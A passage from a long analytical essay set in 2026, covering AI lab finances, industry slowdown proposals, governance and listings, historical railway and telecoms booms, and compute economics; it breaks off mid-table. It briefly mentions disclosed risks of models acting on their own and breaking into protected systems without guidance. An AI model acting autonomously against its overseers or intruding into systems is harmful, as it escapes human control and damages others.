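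OpenAI was already moving in this direction. Three days earlier, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described the company's appeals for outside help. Altman had also told staff that he might try to coordinate a pause with competitors. According to Kanchwala, in *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he wanted safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but did not want to stop development. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he expected the change to have some downside for the company but thought it worthwhile. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he argued that safety, not business pressure, should determine how fast OpenAI moves. Such statements are easy to make, so the training that OpenAI actually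 stopped is better evidence of its priorities.

Chip shares fell on Monday 14 September. Among Korean memory-chip makers, SK Hynix lost more than 6% and Samsung more than 4%, and the American company Micron was down almost 5% before US markets opened. Erik Kratz, an investment manager, said in Reuters' *Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026) that chip makers suffered more than hyperscalers because they depend most on rapid improvement in AI. The fall was modest, given that the main index of US chip shares was still up nearly 60% for the year. Another investor, Chuck Carlson, said he would not believe in a slowdown until he saw orders or construction deals cancelled.

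Even a modest fall matters to the labs, because they rely on chip companies' guarantees and investments. A long slowdown that hurt the chip companies could make it harder for the labs to raise money.

### Could going slower be profitable?

Some investors thought a slowdown might improve returns. Billy Leung of the fund manager Global X told 李 that if sales kept growing while new capabilities arrived a little more slowly, the industry could move from building equipment to making money from what it already had. Kratz thought that a credible safety framework would make long-term spending easier to finance.

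Anthropic's accounts show how large the effect could be. The company made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026). It spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development. If it had cut that spending by a quarter without losing sales, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.7 billion.

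To achieve this, Anthropic would have had to avoid paying for the unused capacity or sell it to customers. It would also have had to keep those customers while they waited longer for its next model, which is much easier if competitors are slowing down too. An agreed slowdown could therefore raise every lab's profits, just as firms in a patent race would all gain if they all spent less. A lab that slowed down alone might just lose business.

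Financial pressure could thus encourage a lab to support a joint slowdown while discouraging it from slowing down alone. An agreement to slow down together would be fragile. Gary Tan, a portfolio manager at Allspring Global Investments, doubted that other companies would be willing to slow down while the technology was changing so quickly.

### Burry's suspicion

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thought the calls for a slowdown were self-serving. *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger* (Mark, 2026) reproduces his argument that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would never become AGI, so there was nothing to slow down. He added that a slowdown would protect established companies from new competitors, that claims of dangerous power make good publicity for a share sale, and that the warnings provided "cover"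 for slowing growth.

Revenue growth was slowing at both companies. OpenAI's revenue rose only 18% between the first and second quarters, and Anthropic's growth slowed sharply in the third. Amodei would have known most of the third-quarter figures when he wrote his post. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public.

Later events fit Burry's theory less well. Anthropic had less weakness to hide after strong sales in October, yet it then strengthened its warning about self-improving AI. OpenAI turned away new subscribers in September because it lacked capacity. That would be odd for a company with too little demand, though still possible, because people on a fixed monthly price can use a lot of computing power without bringing in more revenue. OpenAI also accepted setbacks, including paused research and a delayed model, when a public warning alone would have been enough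 to hide weakness.

Burry's claim that there was nothing to slow down is the weakest part of his argument. A model that can break into well-protected systems without human guidance is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it AGI. His point about established companies is stronger, because they could benefit from a slowdown even if the danger is real. Their financial interest is a good reason to examine the rules they propose, especially any that small competitors would find harder to meet, but it does not make their warnings false.

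### Why the labs want to slow down together

In its prospectus, Anthropic proposed slowing frontier AI development, but most of the proposal depends on the whole industry taking part. As Mowshowitz reads it, the exception is that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside its offices whatever its competitors do. He also thinks the company played down how much it would give up for safety.

OpenAI took a similar position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards but also credits competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power. Labs would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing agreed levels of capability. OpenAI argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before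 labs build more capable AI* (2026). But it did not specify the first capability level or what a lab would have to do to pass the check.

A lab that promises to slow down if everyone else does doesn't have to change anything until the others agree. In September, a law requiring them all to slow down looked unlikely. President Trump called the dangers a hoax two days after Amodei's post, although AI executives were due to meet him at the White House later that month. The promise could still be sincere, because a lab that believes a less careful competitor would take its place has a reason to wait for common rules, whether it is thinking about profit or safety. The better test is what each lab does alone when it has the chance. OpenAI twice stopped some of its training without waiting for other labs.

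On 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not by itself make it safe.

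Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. That choice would help separate the effects of financial pressure from those of rivalry. A lab that badly needs revenue would want to sell its best model as soon as possible, while one mainly worried about its competitors might give up those sales and use the model to build the next one. Keeping a model from the public would protect people from its misuse but do little to slow the race.

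### What a stock market listing changes

A private lab can choose investors who are willing to wait years for a return, but once it lists, anyone can buy or sell its shares and the price changes every day. Carlson told Reuters that once OpenAI and Anthropic were public, "shareholders are going to be demanding of them to continue to grow". At Anthropic's offer price, a 5% fall in its shares would cost shareholders about $75 billion. Managers who expected such a fall if they delayed a model would have a reason to release it on time. Many employees own shares too, so a delay could cost the people responsible for safety tests a lot of money.

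A listing can also relieve pressure, because the money Anthropic raised makes it less likely to need a quick release to pay its bills. It is too early to know which effect is stronger, since the shares have traded only since November. Anthropic's actions before the listing were ambiguous. It was already preparing to list when it decided in August that it had no need to slow down, but Amodei then called for an industry-wide slowdown two months before the sale.

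Anthropic also had to disclose its risks before selling shares. It told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). 虎嗅网 counted nine safety-related risk factors, six of which concerned AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks and models acting on their own. Such disclosures make it harder for managers to deny that they knew of a danger. But a company can warn investors about a risk without reducing it, and the warning may protect the company if they sue. Investors paid more per share than Anthropic had originally asked, so the warnings didn't seem to deter them.

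### What Anthropic's founders and trust can prevent

Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit, which allows them to put safety first. They decide how to strike that balance, so it is clearer that the duty allows a costly pause than that it requires one.

Shareholders who disliked a pause would find it hard to replace those directors, because the trust elects most of the board and the founders use their special share to choose the rest. Even an investor who bought every ordinary share could not take over the board. The trust's members are meant to have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic told investors that the trust's shares and the founders' special share carry no right to profits, but the founders can also own ordinary shares.

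The trust is a weaker check on the founders. Mowshowitz finds that the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, and that it will run the company only after enough founders have left. He thinks it suits general corporate governance but does not see it as an AI safety body. For now, Anthropic's caution depends largely on what its founders believe. They have protected themselves from shareholders who want faster growth, but they still fear falling behind. If they think a competitor would handle powerful AI less responsibly, they may use their freedom to keep racing.

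### Money or rivalry?

Rivalry explains more of the labs' behaviour in 2026 than a shortage of money does. OpenAI was under more financial pressure than Anthropic, yet it paused more visibly and delayed a model while it was looking for investors. When Anthropic filed its prospectus, it had almost twice the cash it needed to pay the following year's computing bills. It had the money to slow down alone, but it wanted its competitors to slow down too.

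OpenAI paused after specific incidents, and in August it did so under a rule it had already written, so neither money nor rivalry explains the timing. Rivalry could help explain why the pauses were so short, with one lasting about two weeks and the other eleven days. But OpenAI had also added safeguards, which gave it safety reasons to resume, and outsiders cannot tell how much longer it would have waited without competitors.

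A lab that falls behind loses customers and then investors, so the fear of losing the race is partly a fear of running out of money. But a lab that only fears future losses still has a valuable business that an accident could damage. Owners with almost nothing left to lose would have much less reason to be careful, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was anywhere near that point in 2026.

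## What happened to competition in the railway and telecoms booms?

No frontier lab has come close to failing, so earlier booms offer the best evidence on how competitors behave when an infrastructure boom disappoints. Railway companies in Britain in the 1840s and telecoms companies in the United States in the late 1990s raced to build networks that earned far less than investors expected. The technology worked, and people still use much of what the companies built, but many of the shareholders who paid for it lost heavily.

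### Railway building outlasted the share boom

Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway at the end of 1843. A few lines paid dividends of 10% when government bonds paid about 3%, so investors rushed to fund new lines. Parliament had to approve each new line, because builders needed the power to force landowners to sell. The figures in the table come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* by the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko (2010).

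| Year | New miles approved | Railway investment | Investment as a share of GDP | Revenue per mile in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0m | 1.0% | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1m | 2.4% | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0m | 5.2% | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9m | 7.3% | £2,129 |
| 1848 | 371 | £33.1m | 5.7% | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1m | 2.5% | £1,918 |

Railway shares peaked in July 1845 and had lost 64% of their value by October 1849. Investment kept rising until 1847, and in 1850 companies still spent as much as they had in 1845. They had put so much money into unfinished lines that completing them for a small return seemed better than abandoning them for nothing. Approvals of new plans fell much sooner, dropping by 70% in 1847 and almost stopping by 1850. Companies eventually built only about half of what Parliament had approved. High spending in 1847 hid the fall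 in new plans, and AI capital spending could mislead people in the same way because labs and cloud companies sign contracts years ahead.

The way railways sold shares also kept money coming in. An investor in a new company might pay a deposit of £1 on a £20 share and owe the other £19 in instalments, known as calls, whenever the directors asked. Odlyzko (2012), in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*, treats those amounts as typical. Because the holder still owed £19, the £1 stake was worth £3 if a fully paid share would have sold for £22, and less than nothing if it would have sold for £18. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that these small deposits let companies finance many schemes at once, and that the calls later pushed share prices down.

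An AI lab's compute commitments also require little cash at first and large fixed payments later. But thousands of individuals, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, owed the railway calls, so a railway could survive if some of them didn't pay. A data-centre owner whose only tenant is one lab loses all its rent if that lab doesn't pay.

Even a severe financial crisis in the autumn of 1847 had little effect on railway investment. Investors had some reason to be patient, because they remembered a smaller railway boom in the 1830s, when shares had crashed but the lines had later paid well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, points out that the earlier boom was wildly speculative and still made money for investors. He thinks its success led people in the 1840s to mistake permanent losses for temporary ones. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, is less critical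 of these investors, and finds that share prices correctly reflected upcoming short-term changes in dividends but not longer-term ones.

### Why profitable railways joined in

Established railway companies with good businesses did much of the building. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma. They might all have been better off if none had expanded, but each had reason to expand once new competitors were arriving and existing ones were growing.

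In 1843 the London and South Western Railway had the only line from London to Southampton, a journey of 80 miles. By 1850 a passenger could instead take the Great Western for the first 56 miles and join the London and South Western at Basingstoke, for a total of 88 miles. The Great Western needed to build only a short connecting line to take much of its neighbour's traffic.

Campbell and Turner measured this competition across the whole network. Using railway timetables, they found the shortest route between every pair of stations, then removed one stretch of line at a time to see whether passengers could still complete the journey. In 1843, established companies had a complete monopoly on 72% of their routes. By 1850 that had fallen to 32%. Some of the alternative routes belonged to the same company, but the monopoly share still fell from 85% to 66% when only other companies' lines were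 counted as alternatives.

They then estimated what would have happened if the established companies had not expanded while others built the new lines. Those companies would have faced even more competition than they did, and mergers alone would have reduced it only slightly. The companies most exposed to competition also expanded the most, which suggests that fear of rivals drove at least part of the building.

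It is less clear that expanding was the right decision. Larger railways earned better returns in 1850, but Campbell and Turner had full profit figures for only 17 companies, and a railway might have been both large and profitable because it started with the best routes. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, calls the expansion a major failure by managers. He argues that the established railways began it in 1843 and 1844, and that their shareholders' high returns depended on the new shares that paid for the expansion. The two accounts disagree about who started the race, but either way a railway could have had good reason to join once its neighbours were building.

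### Who lost money, and who owned the railways

The promoters estimated that the new lines would return about 7%. But construction cost about 50% more than they expected, revenue was 30 to 40% lower, and running costs took half of revenue instead of 40%. With these errors combined, a line that was expected to cost £100 and earn £7 a year after running costs would have cost £150 and earned about £3.80, a return of 2.5%.

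Railway dividends fell from 7.0% of invested capital in 1847 to 2.7% by the end of 1850. Shares in the York and North Midland Railway, which had sold for as much as £120, were down to £20 by late 1849. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that the company's older lines still earned 10.1% for shareholders in 1850, while the lines it added during the boom lost 0.3%.

The railways had taken greater financial risks, but mostly while they were still optimistic. Many leased smaller lines in return for a fixed dividend, or issued preference shares, which paid out before ordinary shares. The recipients of these payments almost always did well, and ordinary shareholders bore the losses. The railways signed these leases because they expected high profits, much as Anthropic signed its largest compute contracts after its revenue had surged.

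Some companies also made their results look better than they were. Odlyzko (2012), in *The Railway Mania*, gives the example of a railway with 250 miles of line in service that paid dividends on the cost of only 150. Shares in a new branch usually earned no dividend until the whole branch had opened, even though the finished part was already bringing in money. George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, went further and committed fraud, which came to light in 1849. Odlyzko argues that the losses arose because the new lines cost too much and earned too little, and that fraud only hid them for a while.

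The railway boom ended with fewer, larger companies. The average established railway operated 36 miles of line in 1843 and 153 in 1850, partly through mergers. One of the merged companies, the London and North Western, had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England. Passengers gained from the overbuilding. Their number rose by 180% during the decade and passenger revenue by 109%, so the average fare fell by about a quarter.

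### How a false number sped up the telecoms race

The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to increase competition between phone companies. Sidak (2003) argues in *The Failure of Good Intentions* that regulators wrongly applied it to benefit competitors rather than consumers. Companies were also racing to carry internet traffic, and many badly misjudged how fast it was growing.

In April 1998, a US Commerce Department paper repeated an estimate that internet traffic doubled every 100 days. The estimate came from UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, traced it through another company's paper to Mike O'Dell, a senior UUNET engineer. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but afterwards it roughly doubled every year. Over three years, doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic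 by almost 2,000, compared with eight for doubling every year.

More than a dozen companies built expensive networks based on the false figure, according to Neowin's *Wildly optimistic data drove telecoms to build fiber glut*, which reproduces an MSNBC story. Many of them laid fibre-optic cable between the same cities. Converge Digest reported that AT&T later complained that WorldCom's traffic reports had become the industry's benchmark and had done it great damage. AT&T competed with WorldCom and had its own reasons to blame it, but a company that believed the figure would have thought its own plans far too cautious.

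A company could fail even with an accurate forecast. Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, planned on demand doubling each year. It expected competitors to struggle to obtain the special fibre, ships and permits, but several obtained them. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002.

Telecoms traffic kept growing through the crash. Odlyzko told CNN Money (2002) that improving technology made it hard for phone companies to earn new revenue from the extra traffic. Each fibre could carry more data every year, so the price of carrying it fell.

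### Vendor loans, fraud and bankruptcies

Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products. In 1998, for example, Lucent agreed to provide up to $2 billion of financing to Winstar, a young wireless company that went bankrupt in April 2001. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* reports that such loans totaled billions of dollars and funded purchases that would not otherwise have happened. The resulting sales looked like real demand until the customers failed, and the lenders lost both the loans and the future orders. Google and Broadcom run a similar risk with their guarantees for Anthropic.

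WorldCom had grown by buying other companies, paying with its own shares as their price rose. When it could no longer grow as fast as investors expected, it began to falsify its accounts, according to IMD (2004), which puts the total fraud at $11 billion. It did this partly by recording running expenses as capital spending, as EBSCO's *WorldCom scandal* explains. A running expense of $100 million reduces that year's profit by $100 million, but the same amount recorded as equipment that will last ten years reduces it by only $10 million. WorldCom used this method for five quarters and would otherwise have reported losses in three of them, according to BTW Media.

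WorldCom is the clearest case in either boom of financial pressure leading a company to behave worse. It responded to disappointing results by lying about its profits, rather than making a bold technical bet as the theory of risk-shifting might suggest. The lie made competitors with honest accounts look worse. In July 2002 WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

By 2001 only 5% of installed fibre was in use, according to the finance blogger Philipp Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* (2026), which doesn't give an original source. The figure probably exaggerates the waste, because most of the cost of a buried cable is in digging the trench, so companies add spare fibres while it is open. But companies that had borrowed to serve a market growing twelvefold every year were still in serious trouble. Dubach counts several dozen bankruptcies and says the networks took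 about a decade to fill up.

New owners bought many of these networks cheaply. ST Telemedia, a Singaporean company, bought a majority of Global Crossing in 2003 for $250 million. WorldCom left bankruptcy as MCI, and Verizon, one of the largest US phone companies, bought it in 2006. An owner who had paid so little could charge low prices and still make a profit, which hurt competitors that were still repaying the full cost of their networks.

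Railways and telecoms companies suffered similar disappointments but fared very differently, probably mainly because of how they had raised their money. Ordinary shareholders had funded most of the railway building, so a railway could cut its dividend to almost nothing and keep running. Telecoms companies had borrowed most of what they spent, so they had to pay interest whatever they earned, and many failed within a couple of years.

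### How large is the AI boom by comparison?

The table divides the total investment in each boom by one year's GDP near its peak.

| Boom | Total investment | One year's GDP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1844–50 | £163m | £604m (1847) | 27% |
| US telecoms, late 1990s | over $500bn, in 2000 prices | about $10.3tn (2000) | about 5% |
| AI, 2024–26 | $1.44tn | about $32tn (US, 2026) | 4.5% |

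The railway figure is the sum of Odlyzko's yearly totals, the telecoms figure comes from Dubach, and the AI figure is Catalyst's count of hyperscaler spending, including planned spending for the rest of 2026. By this measure, the AI boom is close in size to the telecoms boom and far smaller than the railway boom, but it has reached that size in only three years and is still growing.

In the peak year, railway spending was 7.3% of Britain's GDP, though Campbell and Turner cite an estimate of 6.7%. The four largest technology companies plan to spend about $730 billion in 2026, or 2.3% of US GDP. They would have to spend about $2.3 trillion a year to match the railways' share. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital spending reaches about $1.6 trillion in 2031. That would be around 4% of US GDP if the economy grew by 4.5% a year before adjusting for inflation.

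These comparisons are rough because the companies spend some of the money outside the United States and some on things other than AI. The telecoms figure depends even more on what it includes. Odlyzko estimates that the new long-distance fibre networks alone cost around $100 billion, or about 1% of GDP.

A boom's share of GDP is also a poor predictor of whether it will be profitable. The railway boom of the 1830s was much larger relative to the economy than the fibre boom, and it made money for its investors.

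### Which lessons apply to AI?

Wang and Chen call comparisons with earlier technology booms "useful but dangerous" because AI differs in how companies build it, sell it and fit it into other businesses. These differences matter more for some lessons from those booms than for others. People also tend to compare AI with famous crashes, which makes failure look more likely than it is.

Most AI computing capacity is in use, unlike most of the fibre in 2001, and Anthropic and Microsoft even ran short of it in 2026. This makes a sudden collapse less likely but doesn't guarantee a good return. Railway passenger numbers nearly tripled in the 1840s, and internet traffic doubled every year through the telecoms crash, but investors lost money in both cases because revenue grew much more slowly than use. AI has the same problem because the price of a token keeps falling. Revenue per unit of capacity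 would therefore be a better warning sign than the amount of idle equipment. Between 1845 and 1848, railway revenue per mile fell by 27%, even though total railway revenue rose by more than half.

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta also differ from the telecoms builders because their profits could help them survive several bad years that would have bankrupted a company like Global Crossing. They look more like the established railways, which had good businesses and expanded anyway. Profits protected those railways from collapse, but not from overbuilding or poor returns afterwards. Smaller cloud companies and data-centre developers, which borrow heavily, are closer to the telecoms builders. Borrowing is also becoming more common, and Dubach cites a J.P. Morgan projection of $300 billion of highly rated bonds for AI data centres in 2026.

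The history of cheap leftover capacity applies least well to AI. Unused track and fibre could still find customers a decade or more later, but a chip loses much of its earning power within a few years, even if it still works. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* concludes that surplus AI chips could not help new competitors get started as surplus fibre did. That is probably too strong for the first year or two after a crash, when a lab that still had money could rent recent chips at very low prices. Buildings and power connections would stay useful for longer, but a company that entered five years after the crash would have to buy new chips at full price. Cheap capacity would therefore mostly help companies already in the race.

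Unlike track or fibre, AI may also improve the means of its own production. In the 1840s a careful sceptic could estimate how many people and goods would travel by train. Dionysius Lardner, a science writer, published a survey in October 1846 showing that the industry as a whole would earn very little, and investors ignored him. Nobody can make an equally firm estimate for AI, because its value depends partly on whether it speeds up its own development. AI companies therefore have a better excuse than the railways for spending ahead of revenue, but a quarter of disappointing results cannot disprove it.

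If AI does speed up its own research, falling behind would hurt a lab more than it hurt a railway. A railway that built too little in 1846 could still run its trains or merge with a neighbour. A lab that slowed down might be unable to catch up a few years later, even with cheap chips. The railways expanded mainly to protect routes they could have survived without. AI labs believe they have much more to lose, so poor returns are even less likely to make them stop expanding.

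## When could money run short, and what would that do to the race?

AI labs believe they would lose too much if they stopped expanding, but they can expand only while someone funds them. Even if OpenAI meets its own forecasts, it could run out of cash in 2028 or 2029 unless it raises more money. The largest technology companies could keep spending for much longer, though probably without raising their budgets as quickly as they did in 2026.

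### How revenue turns into computing power

A simple formula shows how fast the loop between revenue, compute and better AI can turn. Suppose a lab rents G gigawatts of capacity at a cost of c a year per gigawatt. It uses a share, s, of that capacity to serve customers, and each gigawatt serving customers earns v a year. If the lab spends a share, p, of its revenue on compute, the capacity it can afford next year is

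G × (p × s × v) / c

Dylan Patel, founder of the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, gave rough values for most of these in an August 2026 podcast interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*. He said that labs use about 40% of their compute to serve customers, and that Anthropic has earned as much as $50 billion a year per gigawatt. Renting a gigawatt usually costs $10 to $15 billion a year. If a lab with these figures pays the middle of that price range and spends three-quarters of its revenue on compute, the formula gives 1.2, so the lab could expand by 20% a year without outside money.

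OpenAI tripled its capacity in both 2024 and 2025. The lab in the example would have to earn $125 billion per gigawatt to grow that fast from revenue alone. Labs have therefore relied on investors and suppliers to pay for most of their growth.

The loop can also run backwards. If competition pushed revenue below about $42 billion per gigawatt, the lab could no longer afford its existing capacity. A disappointing model could have the same effect, because more compute doesn't guarantee a product customers like.

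### What forecasters expect

In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that growth in compute would slow because larger projects take longer. A lab could rent a few thousand chips within days, but buying tens of thousands took about half a year, and building a data centre took one to two years. At around $300 billion of equipment, the industry would need new chip factories, which take four to five years to build. Epoch estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to a project, and expected investors to wait for results before paying for the next increase. Allowing for these delays, it projected that a lab would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, instead of around 2030 as the trend at the time implied.

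So far, investors haven't waited to fund more compute. OpenAI's spending on it roughly doubled in the year to mid-2025, and its president later testified that it would triple in 2026, to $50 billion. The construction delays at Microsoft's suppliers fit Epoch's forecast better, since the suppliers had the money but couldn't finish the buildings on time.

Labs could also run out of compute to take over from other companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore increase their compute faster than the world's supply grows by outbidding other buyers. If they began with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the supply tripled, they would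 have about 80% of it within five years.

After that, they could grow only as fast as the industry did. Epoch calculates that quadrupling their compute every year would then require the world's AI capital spending to more than double annually. The market research firm TrendForce expects nine US and Chinese cloud companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If that spending doubled in both 2028 and 2029, it would reach $6 trillion, or roughly 5% of world economic output.

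TrendForce expects the nine companies' spending to grow more slowly in 2027 in percentage terms, but by more in dollars. Spending more than doubled in 2026, rising by about $490 billion to $957 billion. The 60% increase TrendForce forecasts for 2027 would add about $570 billion.

Epoch's 2026 conclusion that finance was unlikely to limit compute soon is weak evidence about 2028 or 2029. SemiAnalysis expects $11 trillion of AI capital spending from 2024 to 2029. Patel thinks companies could pay for about $6 trillion of that from their own cash and would have to borrow the other $5 trillion. This borrowing would be about a hundred times the debt Epoch traced for Anthropic's first large buildout.

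### How many gigawatts can a lab afford?

A gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $40 to $50 billion to build by common estimates, although Patel says these estimates leave out the building and its power supply. Most labs rent instead. The table shows how much capacity a lab could rent next year at $10 to $15 billion per gigawatt if it spent three-quarters of its revenue on compute. That share is generous, since Anthropic spent about half in the second quarter of 2026.

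| Revenue over the next year | Lab now earning $50bn a year, like OpenAI | Lab now earning $80bn a year, like Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Stays flat | 2.5–3.8 GW | 4–6 GW |
| Doubles | 5–7.5 GW | 8–12 GW |
| Triples | 7.5–11.3 GW | 12–18 GW |

Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to each have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If revenue stayed flat, OpenAI could not pay for that much from sales, and Anthropic would be close to its limit. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, according to Epoch AI. Twelve gigawatts would cost $120 to $180 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI could afford in this example even if its revenue tripled.

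Capacity costs far more when a lab needs it in a hurry. SpaceX had finished data centres available when Anthropic was short of compute, and Patel puts SpaceX's prices at $25 to $40 billion a year per gigawatt. Forlini reports that the deals between the two companies give Anthropic access to as much as $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. At SpaceX's prices, a lab could afford less than half the capacity the table shows.

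### How long would OpenAI's cash last?

In July, OpenAI forecast that it would burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Subtracting the $85 billion it now expects to burn in 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 to 2030, or about $64 billion a year. The table shows when OpenAI would run out of money if it raised nothing more, starting from each of the two reported totals for its reserves.

| | $130bn in early December 2026 | $100bn at the end of September 2026 |
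|---|---|---|
| OpenAI burns $40bn in 2027, as it forecasts | Spring 2029 | September 2028 |
| Revenue only doubles in 2027, so it burns $75bn | October 2028 | March 2028 |

These dates come from combining forecasts made in July and December. OpenAI has since raised its forecast for 2026, and if it has also raised its forecasts for later years, its cash would run out sooner. It could make the cash last longer by cutting spending or collecting the $9 billion still missing from its funding round.

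OpenAI would be in trouble well before it ran out of money, because suppliers ask customers that might fail to pay up front. It would therefore want to raise more at least a year before its cash ran out. Its stock market listing is important for raising that money, and Faisal reports that the company has delayed it to the first half of 2027.

OpenAI's building plans are much larger than its reserves. In *OpenAI flambe*, Rochefort (2026) reported that the company had raised its infrastructure budget through 2030 by 25%, to $750 billion. If it spends $50 billion of that in 2026, it will need an average of $175 billion a year from 2027 through 2030. Its $130 billion in reserves would cover about nine months at that rate. However, OpenAI can still cancel any spending it hasn't signed contracts for.

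OpenAI's spending plans have also grown quickly. In February, it gave investors a target of about $600 billion for compute, but its July presentation listed $856 billion for compute and infrastructure (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The later figure may cover more kinds of spending. Between May and July, OpenAI lowered its forecast of cash burn from $305 billion to $278 billion. It can plan to build more and burn less because partners pay for much of the construction. It also expects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, almost ten times its 2026 revenue, which would require growth of about 77% a year.

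### Falling chip rents

In November 2026, the market for rented chips weakened. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). SpaceX cut its price for small clusters from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026) reported that Anthropic had handed back chips. Brokers described AI startups quietly trying to rent out servers they had reserved, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

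Weak demand only partly explains the chip surplus. 财联社 reports that a new US export order left more chips on the American market, while more expensive loans and unfinished data centres reduced the number that AI companies could use. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes the surplus as sudden, which fits a rule change better than a gradual loss of customers. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said prices for the large clusters used to train AI models were still rising. So far, the surplus seems to affect startups and small cloud companies more than frontier labs.

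Lower rents help a lab that is still signing contracts. If renting a gigawatt cost 30% less, the lab in the first example could expand by about 70% a year from its own revenue, instead of 20%. But the chips' owners would earn less, and lenders would be less willing to finance the next data centre. Lower rents could therefore help labs grow for a year or so, then leave them with less new capacity to rent.

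### If one lab fails to raise money

Of the leading labs, OpenAI is the most likely to run short of money. It would probably accept a lower valuation first, then cut spending or sell a large stake to a supplier such as Microsoft. Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX could all continue.

Other companies could start using OpenAI's compute fairly quickly. Patel expects the world to add about 30 gigawatts in 2026 and 50 in 2027, so OpenAI's 5 gigawatts would equal a tenth of the amount added in 2027. Cloud companies own most of what OpenAI rents and could use it for their own models or rent it to other customers. Anthropic could take some of it, but probably not all, since it already spends much of what it can afford on its current capacity.

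Even a lab short of money could probably train another model. Patel estimates that the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Renting that much computing capacity at normal rates would cost $500 million or less. But most of a lab's research compute goes to testing ideas, and the lab would have to cut those experiments. It might release another competitive model, then fall behind a year or two later, while the rest of the industry hardly slowed.

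Safety researchers who lost their jobs could probably find work at other labs, but the failing lab would still have powerful models to protect. If it went bankrupt, its creditors would want to sell those models to the highest bidder, even if another buyer would be more careful. The US government could block a sale to a foreign company, but it has no similar procedure for rejecting a careless American one.

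Earlier layoffs in the technology industry give reason to worry that AI companies short of money might cut safety staff. In November 2022, soon after Musk bought Twitter with about $13 billion of borrowed money, he dismissed about half its staff, including nearly all of the team that studied harm from its algorithms. Microsoft eliminated an AI ethics team in early 2023 when it was highly profitable, so financial trouble is not the only reason companies cut such teams. Both teams did different work from the people who now test frontier models.

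### If credit tightens for everyone

Heavy borrowing by AI companies could make credit scarce. Meta recently borrowed at 5 to 6%, and Patel thinks it would willingly pay 8% because it expects high returns from compute. Lenders would then want higher rates from other borrowers. An extra 2.5 percentage points on $5 trillion of AI debt would cost $125 billion a year.

Data-centre developers and smaller cloud companies would be the first to have to stop building. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could keep going, because their operations brought in roughly $700 billion in cash in the year to September 2026, judging by their capital spending and free cash flow. If they stopped paying dividends and buying back shares, they could spend almost as much in 2027 as in 2026 without borrowing. They could also buy unfinished sites cheaply. Anthropic could live on its reserves for a time. OpenAI would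 be in the same position as in the previous case, but with fewer companies able to rescue it.

Flat spending would still add a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The table shows how the stock would grow if it kept tripling and if spending stopped growing after 2026. It sets the stock at the end of 2025 to 1 and assumes that no chips wear out.

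| End of year | Stock keeps tripling | Spending stays flat after 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 3 |
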